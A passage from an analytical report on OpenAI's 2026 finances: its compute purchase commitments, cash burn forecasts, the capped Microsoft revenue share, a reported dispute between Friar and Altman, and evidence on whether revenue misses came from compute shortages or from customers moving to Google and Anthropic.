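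Adding the price of chips to the value of cloud contracts can also count the same money twice. When Oracle buys Nvidia chips for a data centre that OpenAI will rent, Oracle pays Nvidia and recovers the cost through the rent. A total that includes both the Oracle contract and the chips in Oracle's buildings therefore overstates what OpenAI has to pay.

The strongest evidence is in OpenAI's financial statements, which The Information reviewed. They listed $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Jin's description of OpenAI as "on the hook" for about $600 billion therefore looks fair, if anything a little low. The same statements showed no debt and only $46 million of capital expenditure for the quarter, because OpenAI rents its computing power. Accountants do not record future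 rent of this kind as debt, so the debt figure leaves out nearly all of what the company owes.

The $665 billion figure is also easy to misread. It matches the February projection for training and running models through 2030, possibly by coincidence. In the June note, Rolfes called it OpenAI's "cumulative cash burn" through 2030, which cannot be right. The annual burn forecasts that The Decoder printed total $218 billion from 2026 to 2029, and OpenAI expected to generate cash in 2030.

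Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026), citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI had raised its spending projection after the April report, reaching $750 billion through 2030 by July, because of new agreements with cloud providers. A presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the larger figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

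### Can OpenAI reduce its payments?

Gene Munster, whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg that the company's computing contracts depend on its growth rate. If Munster meant that the payments shrink when growth slows, that would greatly weaken Rolfes's argument. Rolfes wrote that the commitments "do not flex downward", but neither Rolfes nor Munster quoted a contract.

The public documents do not settle the disagreement. AIStockWire found that OpenAI could partly cancel its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, worth $42.4 billion, or about 6% of the total. No document disclosed whether OpenAI could cancel the other $688 billion, which it owes to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

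Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it sold shares to the public, and they give some idea of what such terms look like. AIStockWire said $441.7 billion of its $671.5 billion in signed contracts could not normally be cancelled. These include minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing power. It can leave if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem. Amazon and Microsoft also supply OpenAI and may well have asked it for similar promises, which would support Rolfes. Rolfes wrote in April that Anthropic carried about one-twelfth of OpenAI's obligations, but by November Anthropic's signed contracts were worth more than nine-tenths as much as OpenAI's.

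OpenAI has changed its plans. Apart from cutting the headline figure in February, it dropped an expansion of its main data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Cancels Stargate Expansion, Pivots to Cloud Leasing Ahead of IPO*, a weak source for such a claim. It had also hoped to build its own data centres, but turned to renting because lenders wanted much tougher terms from it than from a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle, according to a report by The Information relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. These are changes to what OpenAI had intended to do, and they do not show that a supplier has let it pay less under a contract it had already signed.

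The suppliers have reasons to be flexible. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia own shares in OpenAI, so forcing it into default would damage their own investments. Oracle is in a harder position because it borrowed to build for OpenAI. Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share cost overruns and savings on their sites, so OpenAI's bill from Oracle may not be entirely fixed, though an overrun would increase it.

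In November Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract and that the Abilene site was nearly complete. This suggests that the two companies were going ahead with the contract seven months after the Journal's article, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI could pay for the data centres, which was Friar's question. OpenAI was also still signing new deals. In August, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that Nvidia would support a site in Ohio with up to $105 billion. OpenAI had secured up to about eight gigawatts there, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due by 2028. That support makes it easier for OpenAI to keep building, but it may also mean that lenders still did not want to rely on OpenAI alone.

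### The cap on payments to Microsoft

OpenAI did get better terms from one partner, Microsoft, in an agreement renegotiated on 27 April. Microsoft still receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, but it can collect no more than $38 billion in total through 2030. Rolfes estimated in June that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $108 billion to $135 billion, which is $70 billion to $97 billion more than the cap. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, took the agreement as a possible sign that OpenAI was trying to shore up its revenue.

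The savings come late. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion limit once it has earned $190 billion. If the count began in 2026, the company's December forecasts would bring it to about $140 billion by the end of 2027, so it would reach the limit during 2028. Rolfes also expected the cap to take effect around then. Until that point OpenAI pays Microsoft as much as before, and the agreement does nothing for 2027, the year in which Rolfes expected the Oracle bill to exceed revenue. (The June note also puts Microsoft's share for the first quarter of 2026 at only about 5% because of the cap, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement announced after the quarter had ended.)

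The July presentation's forecast of $278 billion in cash burn presumably already accounts for the cap, because OpenAI prepared it about three months after the agreement. Subtracting the savings from that figure would probably count them twice. The terms after 2030 are undisclosed, and Rolfes considered them the most important unknown in OpenAI's finances.

### The reported dispute between Friar and Altman

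Altman had argued for years that a shortage of computing power was the main limit on OpenAI's growth, and he wanted to secure as much as possible. By the spring of 2026, Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which sometimes put them at odds with Altman, according to the Journal article, republished by Mint. Finance chiefs usually report to the chief executive, but in 2025 Friar began reporting to Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, according to The Information, as cited by PYMNTS. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, a few weeks before the Journal's article.

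Friar and Altman denied any disagreement at least twice that month. They told The Information that they were "fully aligned" on the importance of computing power and had both been "directly involved in every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. That contradicts the claim that Altman had left Friar out of some discussions, unless those discussions did not involve consequential compute decisions. When the Journal published its article three weeks later, they said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

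Rolfes saw the second denial as evidence for the Journal's account. When a chief executive and a finance chief feel they have to call a report "ridiculous", Rolfes wrote, "the report is usually close to accurate". PitchBook's note includes no count of past denials to support this.

A denial is evidence of a dispute only if executives are more likely to deny a true report than a false one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the dispute is real, and that OpenAI would deny a true report 90% of the time and a false one 95% of the time. After the denial, the reader should put the chance at:

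(0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 59%

The denial has made almost no difference. A reader could reach 73% only by believing that OpenAI would leave half of all false reports of this kind unanswered. That is unlikely, because the company was preparing to sell shares and its suppliers' share prices moved with its reputation. Friar and Altman had answered the earlier report in almost the same words, so the second statement looks like the company's standard reply.

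Later reporting fits the claim of a dispute better than it fits the denial. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026) relays a July article in which the Journal again described spending on cloud computing as a source of tension between Altman and Friar. This is not independent confirmation, because the article comes from the same newspaper and its source for the new spending figure was also anonymous. If Friar did want to slow the spending, the increase from $600 billion to $750 billion suggests that Altman had won the argument by then, or that the new contracts had changed Friar's mind.

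### Cash burn and cash held

OpenAI can pay bills larger than its revenue for as long as it has cash or can raise more. Its forecasts of how much cash it would use have changed a lot:

| Date of forecast | Cash burn in 2026 | Cash burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | About $8 billion | About $20 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion |
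| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

The first three forecasts come from The Decoder, and the last from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relayed reporting from The Information. The forecast for 2026 rose more than fivefold in less than two years.

Nearly all of the last increase came in the second half of the year. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI First-Quarter Cash Burn Reaches $3.7 Billion Ahead of Planned US IPO* (2026). To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. Rolfes's June note gives the first-quarter burn as about $7 billion, but that figure is OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which also includes costs that did not use cash in those three months.

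The increase in cash burn came from higher spending, not weak revenue. In February OpenAI expected $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of cash burn for 2026, which implies spending of about $55 billion. By December it expected revenue of $35 billion, according to Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), and the implied spending had risen by nearly half, to about $80 billion. Rolfes and Friar had worried that revenue would fall behind a fixed bill, but the bill grew during 2026.

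Stan pointed out that the $278 billion of burn in OpenAI's July presentation was an improvement on the $305 billion it had projected in May. But the February forecasts add up to a net burn of $179 billion for the same five years, about $100 billion less than the July figure. The July forecast also relied on higher sales, with 2030 revenue of $350 billion, up from more than $280 billion in the February forecast.

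OpenAI's cash grew because investors put in money faster than the company spent it. Analytics Insight reported about $40 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $73 billion at the end of March. Fakti, citing The Information, reported more than $100 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet by December. The last two figures are compatible, since "more than $100 billion" could mean well above that amount and SoftBank had another payment due in October.

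With $130 billion, OpenAI could cover the $40 billion it expected to burn in 2027 and have $90 billion left. If its revenue that year were 20% below the $105 billion forecast and its spending did not change, it would burn $61 billion and end the year with $69 billion. By the end of November, its annualised revenue had fallen behind internal expectations by about the same percentage. OpenAI would therefore be unable to pay in 2027 only if something much worse than the shortfalls reported so far happened, such as another jump in spending like the one in 2026.

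The danger begins in 2028. In February OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion that year, almost all of the $90 billion, and the Financial Times reported that the money raised in March could run out then. If OpenAI burns $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, the July plan implies that it will burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. Beyond the $90 billion, OpenAI would need about $100 billion from new investors or lenders, even if it met its revenue forecasts. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from July and December. But it supports a narrower claim than the one Rolfes made in April: OpenAI has promised more than its customers are expected to pay for by 2030, and it can keep those promises only if investors continue to make up the difference.

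## The view that OpenAI was short of computing power, not customers

Unlike Rolfes, OpenAI and its defenders argued that customers wanted more AI than OpenAI could supply, so the computing power it had contracted for would bring in enough revenue to pay for itself.

### What OpenAI denied and what it left unanswered

OpenAI called the Journal's article "prime clickbait" and said its businesses were "firing on all cylinders", in a statement Durán quoted in *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. Spokesman Steve Sharpe said the enterprise business was "in the best place it has ever been", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. OpenAI also called computing capacity "the great enabler" of better products, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI pushes back on report of missed internal targets* (2026). These remarks do not contradict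 most of what Jin reported, because a business can be in its best state ever and still be behind plan.

| The Journal's claim | OpenAI's public reply in the days that followed |
|---|---|
| Altman and Friar were at odds over spending | Denied in their joint statement |
| OpenAI's leaders were pulling back from buying computing power | Denied in the same statement |
| Several monthly revenue targets missed in early 2026 | Friar would not say that OpenAI had hit every target |
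| Ground lost to Anthropic among programmers and businesses | Praise for the enterprise business, with no comparison |
| Friar feared OpenAI might be unable to pay for future contracts | No direct answer |
| ChatGPT missed its 2025 user and revenue targets | No answer |
| Subscribers were defecting | No answer |
| The board questioned the data-centre deals | No answer |

Friar gave the fullest reply on 30 April, in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). She said OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level", but did not want to claim that "we hit on absolutely everything", which comes close to confirming that it had missed something. The two remarks could both be true, but OpenAI declined to give the revenue figures that would have shown whether it was ahead of its plan overall.

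OpenAI did not say in any of these statements that a shortage of computing power had caused the misses. That explanation comes from combining Friar's "vertical wall of demand" with what the company had been telling investors since January.

### The memo to investors

On 8 April, almost three weeks before the Journal's article, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim quoted long passages from it in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI's investors had good reason at the time to wonder whether they had backed the wrong company, because Anthropic had announced on 6 April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, more than OpenAI's, and had just unveiled a powerful new model called Mythos.

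OpenAI argued that demand for AI had grown faster than cautious companies had planned for, and that a company without enough reserved capacity would have to ration its products and lose customers to a better-supplied rival. "Compute is now a product constraint," it wrote. Amodei had accused unnamed competitors of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, with their spending. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive", according to Ghaffary in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*.

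| Year | OpenAI's capacity, in gigawatts | Anthropic's capacity, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | — |
| 2024 | 0.6 | — |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | — | 3 to 4 |
| 2027 | "Low-double-digit" | 7 to 8 |
| 2030 | About 30 | — |

At the end of 2025 OpenAI's lead was therefore about a third, and most of the advantage it described lay in the future. It had identified just over 8 of the 30 gigawatts it wanted by 2030, and Kim's source said it had prospects for another 14. The day after it sent the memo, OpenAI paused a planned project in Britain because of energy costs. All the figures for Anthropic are a competitor's guesses, in a memo meant to reassure OpenAI's recent investors.

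### How a shortage holds back revenue

Friar had made a simpler version of the argument in January. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. This does not show that a lack of capacity held sales back. A company that expects more customers rents more data centres, so the two figures would rise together even if OpenAI had never turned anyone away.

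Every answer from an AI model takes time on a chip. When customers ask for more than the chips can handle, the company has to refuse some requests, slow everyone down, raise its prices or let the service fail. Developers who use the API pay for each request, so a refused request is a lost sale. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so a usage limit costs the company money only if they cancel or decide against a more expensive plan. Free users bring in money only through advertising. A shortage should therefore hurt sales to developers and businesses first, and subscriptions later and less directly.

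A shortage of computing power can also delay or kill products. "We're making some very tough trades at the moment," Friar said in a remark quoted by Tunguz about projects OpenAI was giving up for lack of computing power. In March it closed Sora, its video-generation app, to free capacity for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. An estimate in The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* put Sora's running costs at about $15 million a day. That would be $5.5 billion a year, more than a fifth of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time. Closing Sora saved money as well as freeing chips, so the decision fits Rolfes's reading about as well as OpenAI's.

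OpenAI was rationing Codex too. The Decoder reported that in early April OpenAI began charging business customers by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) instead of a flat price per message. It also changed its cheaper Plus subscription to favour short coding sessions over long ones, and introduced a $100 plan for heavier users.

### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic was in a worse position. Its API was available 98.95% of the time, compared with an industry standard of 99.99%. Over a 30-day month, that means about seven and a half hours offline instead of about four minutes. Some business customers left for competitors because of the outages, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). In April, Anthropic's pricing page showed some visitors that the $20-a-month plan no longer included its coding tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that the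 company's head of growth later said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups.

Other coding tools had the same trouble. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot temporarily stopped accepting new customers on three of its plans, according to Digital Today, and a smaller competitor, Windsurf, introduced daily and weekly quotas. The main cause was the spread of agents, AI programs that work through a long task by themselves and use far more tokens than a chatbot.

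The best evidence for a shortage is the price of renting chips, because it does not depend on what any AI company told its investors. An Nvidia Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour that spring, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Tunguz. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A customer that had signed a long contract at a fixed price would have avoided both increases, which is the advantage OpenAI was claiming.

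Amodei admitted that Anthropic had bought too little computing power. He told a developers' conference that it had planned for tenfold growth a year "and yet we saw 80x", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*. The 80x figure is one quarter's growth projected over a year, so the business roughly tripled in three months. OpenAI was right that Anthropic had made the opposite mistake from the one in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

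But Anthropic got more capacity quickly. It announced that it had agreed to rent the whole of a data centre called Colossus 1 from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which gave it more than 300 megawatts within a month, and that it had doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits. The price was high, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 according to a briefing on the same page as The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice. The deal weakens the memo's case for buying early, because a company that had bought too little could still catch up by paying more, without committing itself for years.

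### The growth OpenAI pointed to

On the day the shares fell, Rittenhouse Research complained on X that the Journal had ignored GPT-5.5 and the updated Codex, though Jin had mentioned both. OpenAI agreed with Rittenhouse from its press account and listed "breakout Codex growth" among "the real leading indicators", according to Estrada. Codex had three million weekly users in early April, up from two million less than a month before, and The Information credited it with boosting revenue in the first quarter. But OpenAI reportedly missed its revenue goal that quarter, so Codex's growth had not been enough to close the gap.

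OpenAI also had nine million paying business users, four times as many as in September 2025. In December the company told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. The doubling is better evidence of strong business demand than anything OpenAI published in April, although the company gave no dollar amount.

OpenAI began its advertising trial on 9 February, and the business passed $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By then tens of thousands of advertisers were using it. Friar said in early December that annualised advertising revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*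 (2026).

The last figure is much weaker than the others. Friar got it by multiplying the revenue from Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest advertising days of the year, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN, and acknowledged that it would take time for $3 billion to become the normal pace. ChatGPT sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day in November.

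OpenAI had told investors in April that it expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It almost certainly missed that by a wide margin. Suppose, generously, that advertising had run at $1 billion a year from the day it launched until the end of August, at $2 billion from September to November, and at $3 billion for all of December:

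$0.56 billion + $0.50 billion + $0.25 billion = $1.31 billion

The true figure must be lower, because the business started from zero. Computing power was probably not the obstacle. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* reports that OpenAI was expanding cautiously in the spring, so it had few places to show advertisements and often failed to deliver the ones it had sold.

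### The outside defenders and their interests

Gene Munster, whose firm Deepwater holds OpenAI shares, told Roytburg that OpenAI's business was "likely doubling year over year" and that Codex could keep it growing at that pace. Munster rejected the common view that programmers preferred Claude, saying, "If you're serious about developing, you're using GPT-5, you're using Codex". Munster's evidence was the experience of one Deepwater affiliate that used both tools. There was some wider support in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, in which Asplund described developers returning to OpenAI for GPT-5.5 as Anthropic's service worsened and its limits tightened, and judged that OpenAI had the capacity to take them.

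Roytburg inferred that, if Munster was right, some of the weak revenue dated from before Codex took off and would correct itself. This is the most persuasive form of the defence, because it is consistent with the Journal's facts and yields the prediction that revenue should pick up over the summer. It did, and by the end of September OpenAI's annualised revenue was about twice its March level.

Wedbush, where Dan Ives works, wrote that it saw very strong demand from both consumers and businesses, and added, "we strongly disagree with the notion that growth is weakening". The passages Estrada quoted contain no figures. Wedbush's claim is hard to defend for user growth, at least, because OpenAI's own count barely rose between February and the end of March. Ives also has a commercial interest in confidence about AI, because an exchange-traded fund of AI shares carries his name.

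Oracle posted on X that it was building capacity for OpenAI to meet "rapidly growing demand", according to Yahoo Finance's *Oracle, CoreWeave back OpenAI after report says ChatGPT developer missed sales*. Oracle sees how much computing power OpenAI orders and uses, so it knows more than most outsiders. But it had borrowed heavily on the strength of the contract and its shares were falling, so it had a strong incentive to defend OpenAI. CoreWeave was more guarded, calling OpenAI "a terrific partner, but not our only one". The second half of that sentence suggests that CoreWeave had some worries about OpenAI, though it may also have reassured CoreWeave's own shareholders.

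### Which misses could a shortage explain?

A shortage of computing power could explain part of OpenAI's revenue shortfall in early 2026. Its API was handling 15 billion tokens a minute for developers and businesses in March, up from 6 billion in October. If OpenAI had to limit how much those customers could use, it lost sales that it might have counted on when it set its targets.

It is much harder to explain why OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic in those same months. Anthropic had less computing power, by OpenAI's own estimate, and more outages. A shortage across the industry should have slowed both companies, and it should have sent customers to the one with more capacity. Some did move that way, but Anthropic still grew faster. Dividing each company's annualised revenue in the spring by its capacity at the end of 2025 gives a rough comparison:

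OpenAI: $25 billion ÷ 1.9 gigawatts = $13 billion per gigawatt

Anthropic: $30 billion ÷ 1.4 gigawatts = $21 billion per gigawatt

Both companies had added capacity by the spring, and they may not count revenue in the same way, so the exact ratio means little. The gap is probably this large because OpenAI used much of its capacity on hundreds of millions of free users, while Anthropic sold mainly to subscribers and businesses. Extra computing power would have raised OpenAI's revenue only if it had gone to customers willing to pay.

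The memo also weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power was to blame. OpenAI told investors that its capacity allowed it to be "more generous with builders" than Anthropic, while Friar was saying that it had too little to do everything it wanted. Both can be true, because the first statement compares OpenAI with a rival and the second compares it with its own ambitions. A shortage could explain why OpenAI did not grow even faster, but not why it lost business to a competitor with less computing power.

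Subscriber defections are another difficulty for this view. Slow answers and tight limits can drive subscribers away, as Anthropic found with its business customers, but the Journal's sources blamed Google's Gemini for ChatGPT's lost market share, and OpenAI did not offer another reason. Digiday, using estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia, also reported that the average time regular users spent with ChatGPT fell from 25.2 minutes a day in early March to 20.6 in mid-May. That decline would be surprising if users wanted more than OpenAI could give them, although stricter limits on free accounts would have had the same effect.

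By the autumn, a shortage of computing power was an even less convincing explanation. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and insiders said customers had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A company short of capacity has customers waiting to spend more, so the problem was with demand for OpenAI's products. The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of the new GPT-6.2 model, which one early tester did not recommend over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. That can explain only part of the flat revenue, because OpenAI did not release GPT-6.2 until mid-November.

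Computing power was still scarce enough to affect OpenAI's decisions. In a memo to staff in early December, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replaced weekly active users with revenue as the company's most important business measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Brockman wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes", and that it would sometimes build new capabilities first for customers who could pay and offer them to everyone later. By then, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, the great majority of whom used it for free.

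## The view that customers were moving to Google and Anthropic

If customers were moving more of their business to rivals, OpenAI could also have missed its targets while demand for AI was as strong as Friar said. Anna Macdonald of the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown said competitors were "stealing a march from both sides", in a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished. The Journal's sources had said that OpenAI lost ground to Google among consumers in late 2025 and to Anthropic among programmers and businesses in early 2026. The loss to Anthropic is much better documented, although many of the figures quoted for both losses come from companies with a stake in the matter.

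### Consumers and Google's Gemini

Google publishes monthly user counts for Gemini, which are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly counts for ChatGPT. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that Gemini had 750 million users, without mentioning that the figure was monthly. By July the figure was 950 million, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which relayed reporting from The Information. Someone who opens Gemini once a month is in Google's total but would appear in only one of that month's four or so weekly counts, so 950 million monthly users could mean anything from about 220 million to 950 million in an average week. Even the top of that range is below ChatGPT's count at the time, which was close to one billion a week.

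The most quoted evidence for a shift is ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites. Rolfes wrote in June that it had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in 12 months, citing a page of statistics in SQ Magazine. The figures come from Similarweb, which sells estimates of website traffic to marketers. Verma (2026), in *SimilarWeb Report Shows ChatGPT’s Share Falling While Gemini Grows Fast*, dates the 64.5% to 2 January, so it was five months old when PitchBook published Rolfes's article. By then ChatGPT's share had fallen further, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

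These figures leave out phone apps, where Fortune (2026) reported a similar decline using estimates from Apptopia. Gemini's website share for January 2026 comes from Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*.

| Measure | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Another large gainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, Similarweb's tracker | January 2025 to January 2026 | 86.7% to 64.5% | 21.5% at the end | — |
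| Website visits, Similarweb's later report | June 2025 to May 2026 | About 76% to 53% | Under 9% to 27–28% | Claude, about 2% to almost 9% |
| Chatbot apps, Apptopia | January 2025 to January 2026 | 69.1% to 45.3% | 14.7% to 25.2% | Grok, 1.6% to 15.2% |

ChatGPT's share fell mostly because the market grew. Similarweb found that visits to ChatGPT's website stayed roughly flat over the year to May 2026. If that is right, total visits to AI websites must have grown by about 43% (76 ÷ 53 = 1.43), and almost all the extra visits went to other companies. Some ChatGPT users had probably moved from the website to the ChatGPT app, which was still growing. That would lower the website's share even if nobody switched to Google, but it cannot explain why ChatGPT's share of the app market also fell.

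In apps, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, benefited more from ChatGPT's decline than Google's Gemini did, though the Journal's sources blamed only Gemini. ChatGPT lost 23.8 percentage points, while Grok gained 13.6 and Gemini gained 10.5.

These shares are also hard to connect to the missed revenue target. ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2025, so a free user who left for Gemini that year cost OpenAI no revenue directly and saved it some computing power. The shortfall has to come from people who cancelled a subscription or would otherwise have bought one, and neither Similarweb nor Apptopia separates them from other users. The Information reported in July that OpenAI still had a large lead in paying consumers. There is little evidence that Gemini caused the 2025 revenue miss beyond the word of the Journal's anonymous sources.

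### Other reasons for ChatGPT's slower growth

The Information blamed the slowdown in the autumn of 2025 on stronger competition and a backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5 model, according to PYMNTS. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it removed older models from ChatGPT. Many users preferred the older models, and OpenAI soon brought one back for subscribers.

The timing of the traffic losses points more to Google than to GPT-5. PPC Land (2026) gives Similarweb's figures for several months of 2025, from which one can work out how fast ChatGPT was losing share:

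| Period | Change in ChatGPT's share | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 86.6% to 78.3% | −1.7 points |
| June to October 2025 | 78.3% to 72.9% | −1.4 points |
| October 2025 to early January 2026 | 72.9% to 64.5% | About −3 points |

ChatGPT lost share no faster in the months around GPT-5's release than before. It began losing share faster afterwards, around when Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November. The Christmas holidays complicate this, because students and office workers use chatbots less then. But Search Engine Journal reported that visits to Gemini rose by 49% over the 12 weeks to early January while OpenAI's fell by 22%, and a holiday should have reduced both. GPT-5 may still have mattered, since disappointed users had more reason to try a new rival.

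The market as a whole still had room to grow. Similarweb counted 655 million unique visitors to AI websites in the year to May 2026, 57% more than a year earlier, and visits grew by 70%. ChatGPT may already have reached most of the people willing to seek out a chatbot, which would leave it less room to grow. Google could show Gemini to people who had never looked for a chatbot, because they already used its search engine, office software and phones.

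Cheaper subscriptions could have reduced revenue without any loss of customers. OpenAI introduced a budget plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 and brought it to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, compared with $20 for Plus. A subscriber who moves from Plus to Go pays $12 a month less, which is 60% of the revenue OpenAI would lose from a cancellation, but does not count as churn. Since American subscribers could not switch to Go until January, the plan explains little of the 2025 miss. It might explain more of the misses in early 2026, but OpenAI has not published how many people downgraded.

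### Businesses, programmers and Anthropic's Claude

Rolfes also wrote that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models in the first quarter of 2026, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. These figures again came through SQ Magazine, but they originated in the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on AI in business (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The report described a survey of 495 American executives and technical leaders, who estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by company size and compared the result with published financial figures.

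Menlo carried out the survey between 7 and 25 November 2025, so it doesn't cover the first quarter of 2026. Rolfes's chart has a note that the 2026 data "is interpolated", but the numbers are identical to Menlo's for 2025. The chart compares them with figures for "~18 months ago", 50% for OpenAI and 24% for Anthropic, but Menlo reported the OpenAI figure for 2023 and the Anthropic figure for 2024. By combining the two years, Rolfes made OpenAI's decline look faster than it was.

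Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as its report discloses. Its measure also favors Anthropic, because it covers only spending on APIs. Menlo counted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their office staff, in a separate category. The venture capital firm a16z, which owns shares in OpenAI, surveyed heads of information technology at large companies and got the opposite ranking, with OpenAI receiving about 56% of their spending. Each investor's survey therefore ranked its own investment first, though differences in whom they asked and what they counted could explain that without any dishonesty. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining ground. The a16z survey found that it had gained more than any other leading developer since May 2025, which is more convincing because it ran against a16z's interest.

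When OpenAI's managers set their targets, they could have allowed for a trend that was already visible in 2025. Customers moving to Anthropic can therefore explain the misses in 2026 only if Anthropic grew faster than those managers expected. It probably did, since its growth surprised even its own chief executive.

The best evidence for those months comes from Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards and spending software and can see what its customers pay for. Its economist Ara Kharazian publishes a monthly index of the share of them that pay each AI company. In April 2026, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). In January, 19.5% had paid Anthropic and 35.9% had paid OpenAI.

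Ramp's 70,000 customers are disproportionately fast-growing technology companies, which are the most likely to want a coding tool. The index counts how many companies pay, regardless of how much. It also misses most of Google's business customers, because Gemini comes with Google's office software at no extra charge. OpenAI responded that it was "driving enterprise transformation at scale", according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). It had earlier said it was on course to earn more than Anthropic in 2026.

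By early April Anthropic led OpenAI by about $5 billion in annualised revenue, but over the first quarter as a whole OpenAI was still very slightly ahead. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to its IPO filing, which Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites. Rolfes gave Anthropic's expected revenue for the second quarter as about $10.9 billion. That leaves about $5.4 billion for the first quarter, compared with OpenAI's $5.7 billion. (Rolfes also put Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of March at $47 billion to $50 billion, which conflicts with the $30 billion that Anthropic announced a week later and probably belongs to May.)

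The two companies may count sales through partners differently, and this can matter more than the gap in April. In October, reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue fell from $70 billion to about $50 billion because the higher figure had included partners' gross revenue, according to *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a bearish market commentary reposted by Freedom Bunker. By December there was no longer much doubt about the ranking. The Journal stated without qualification that OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic, in text carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

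### Customers lost and customers never won

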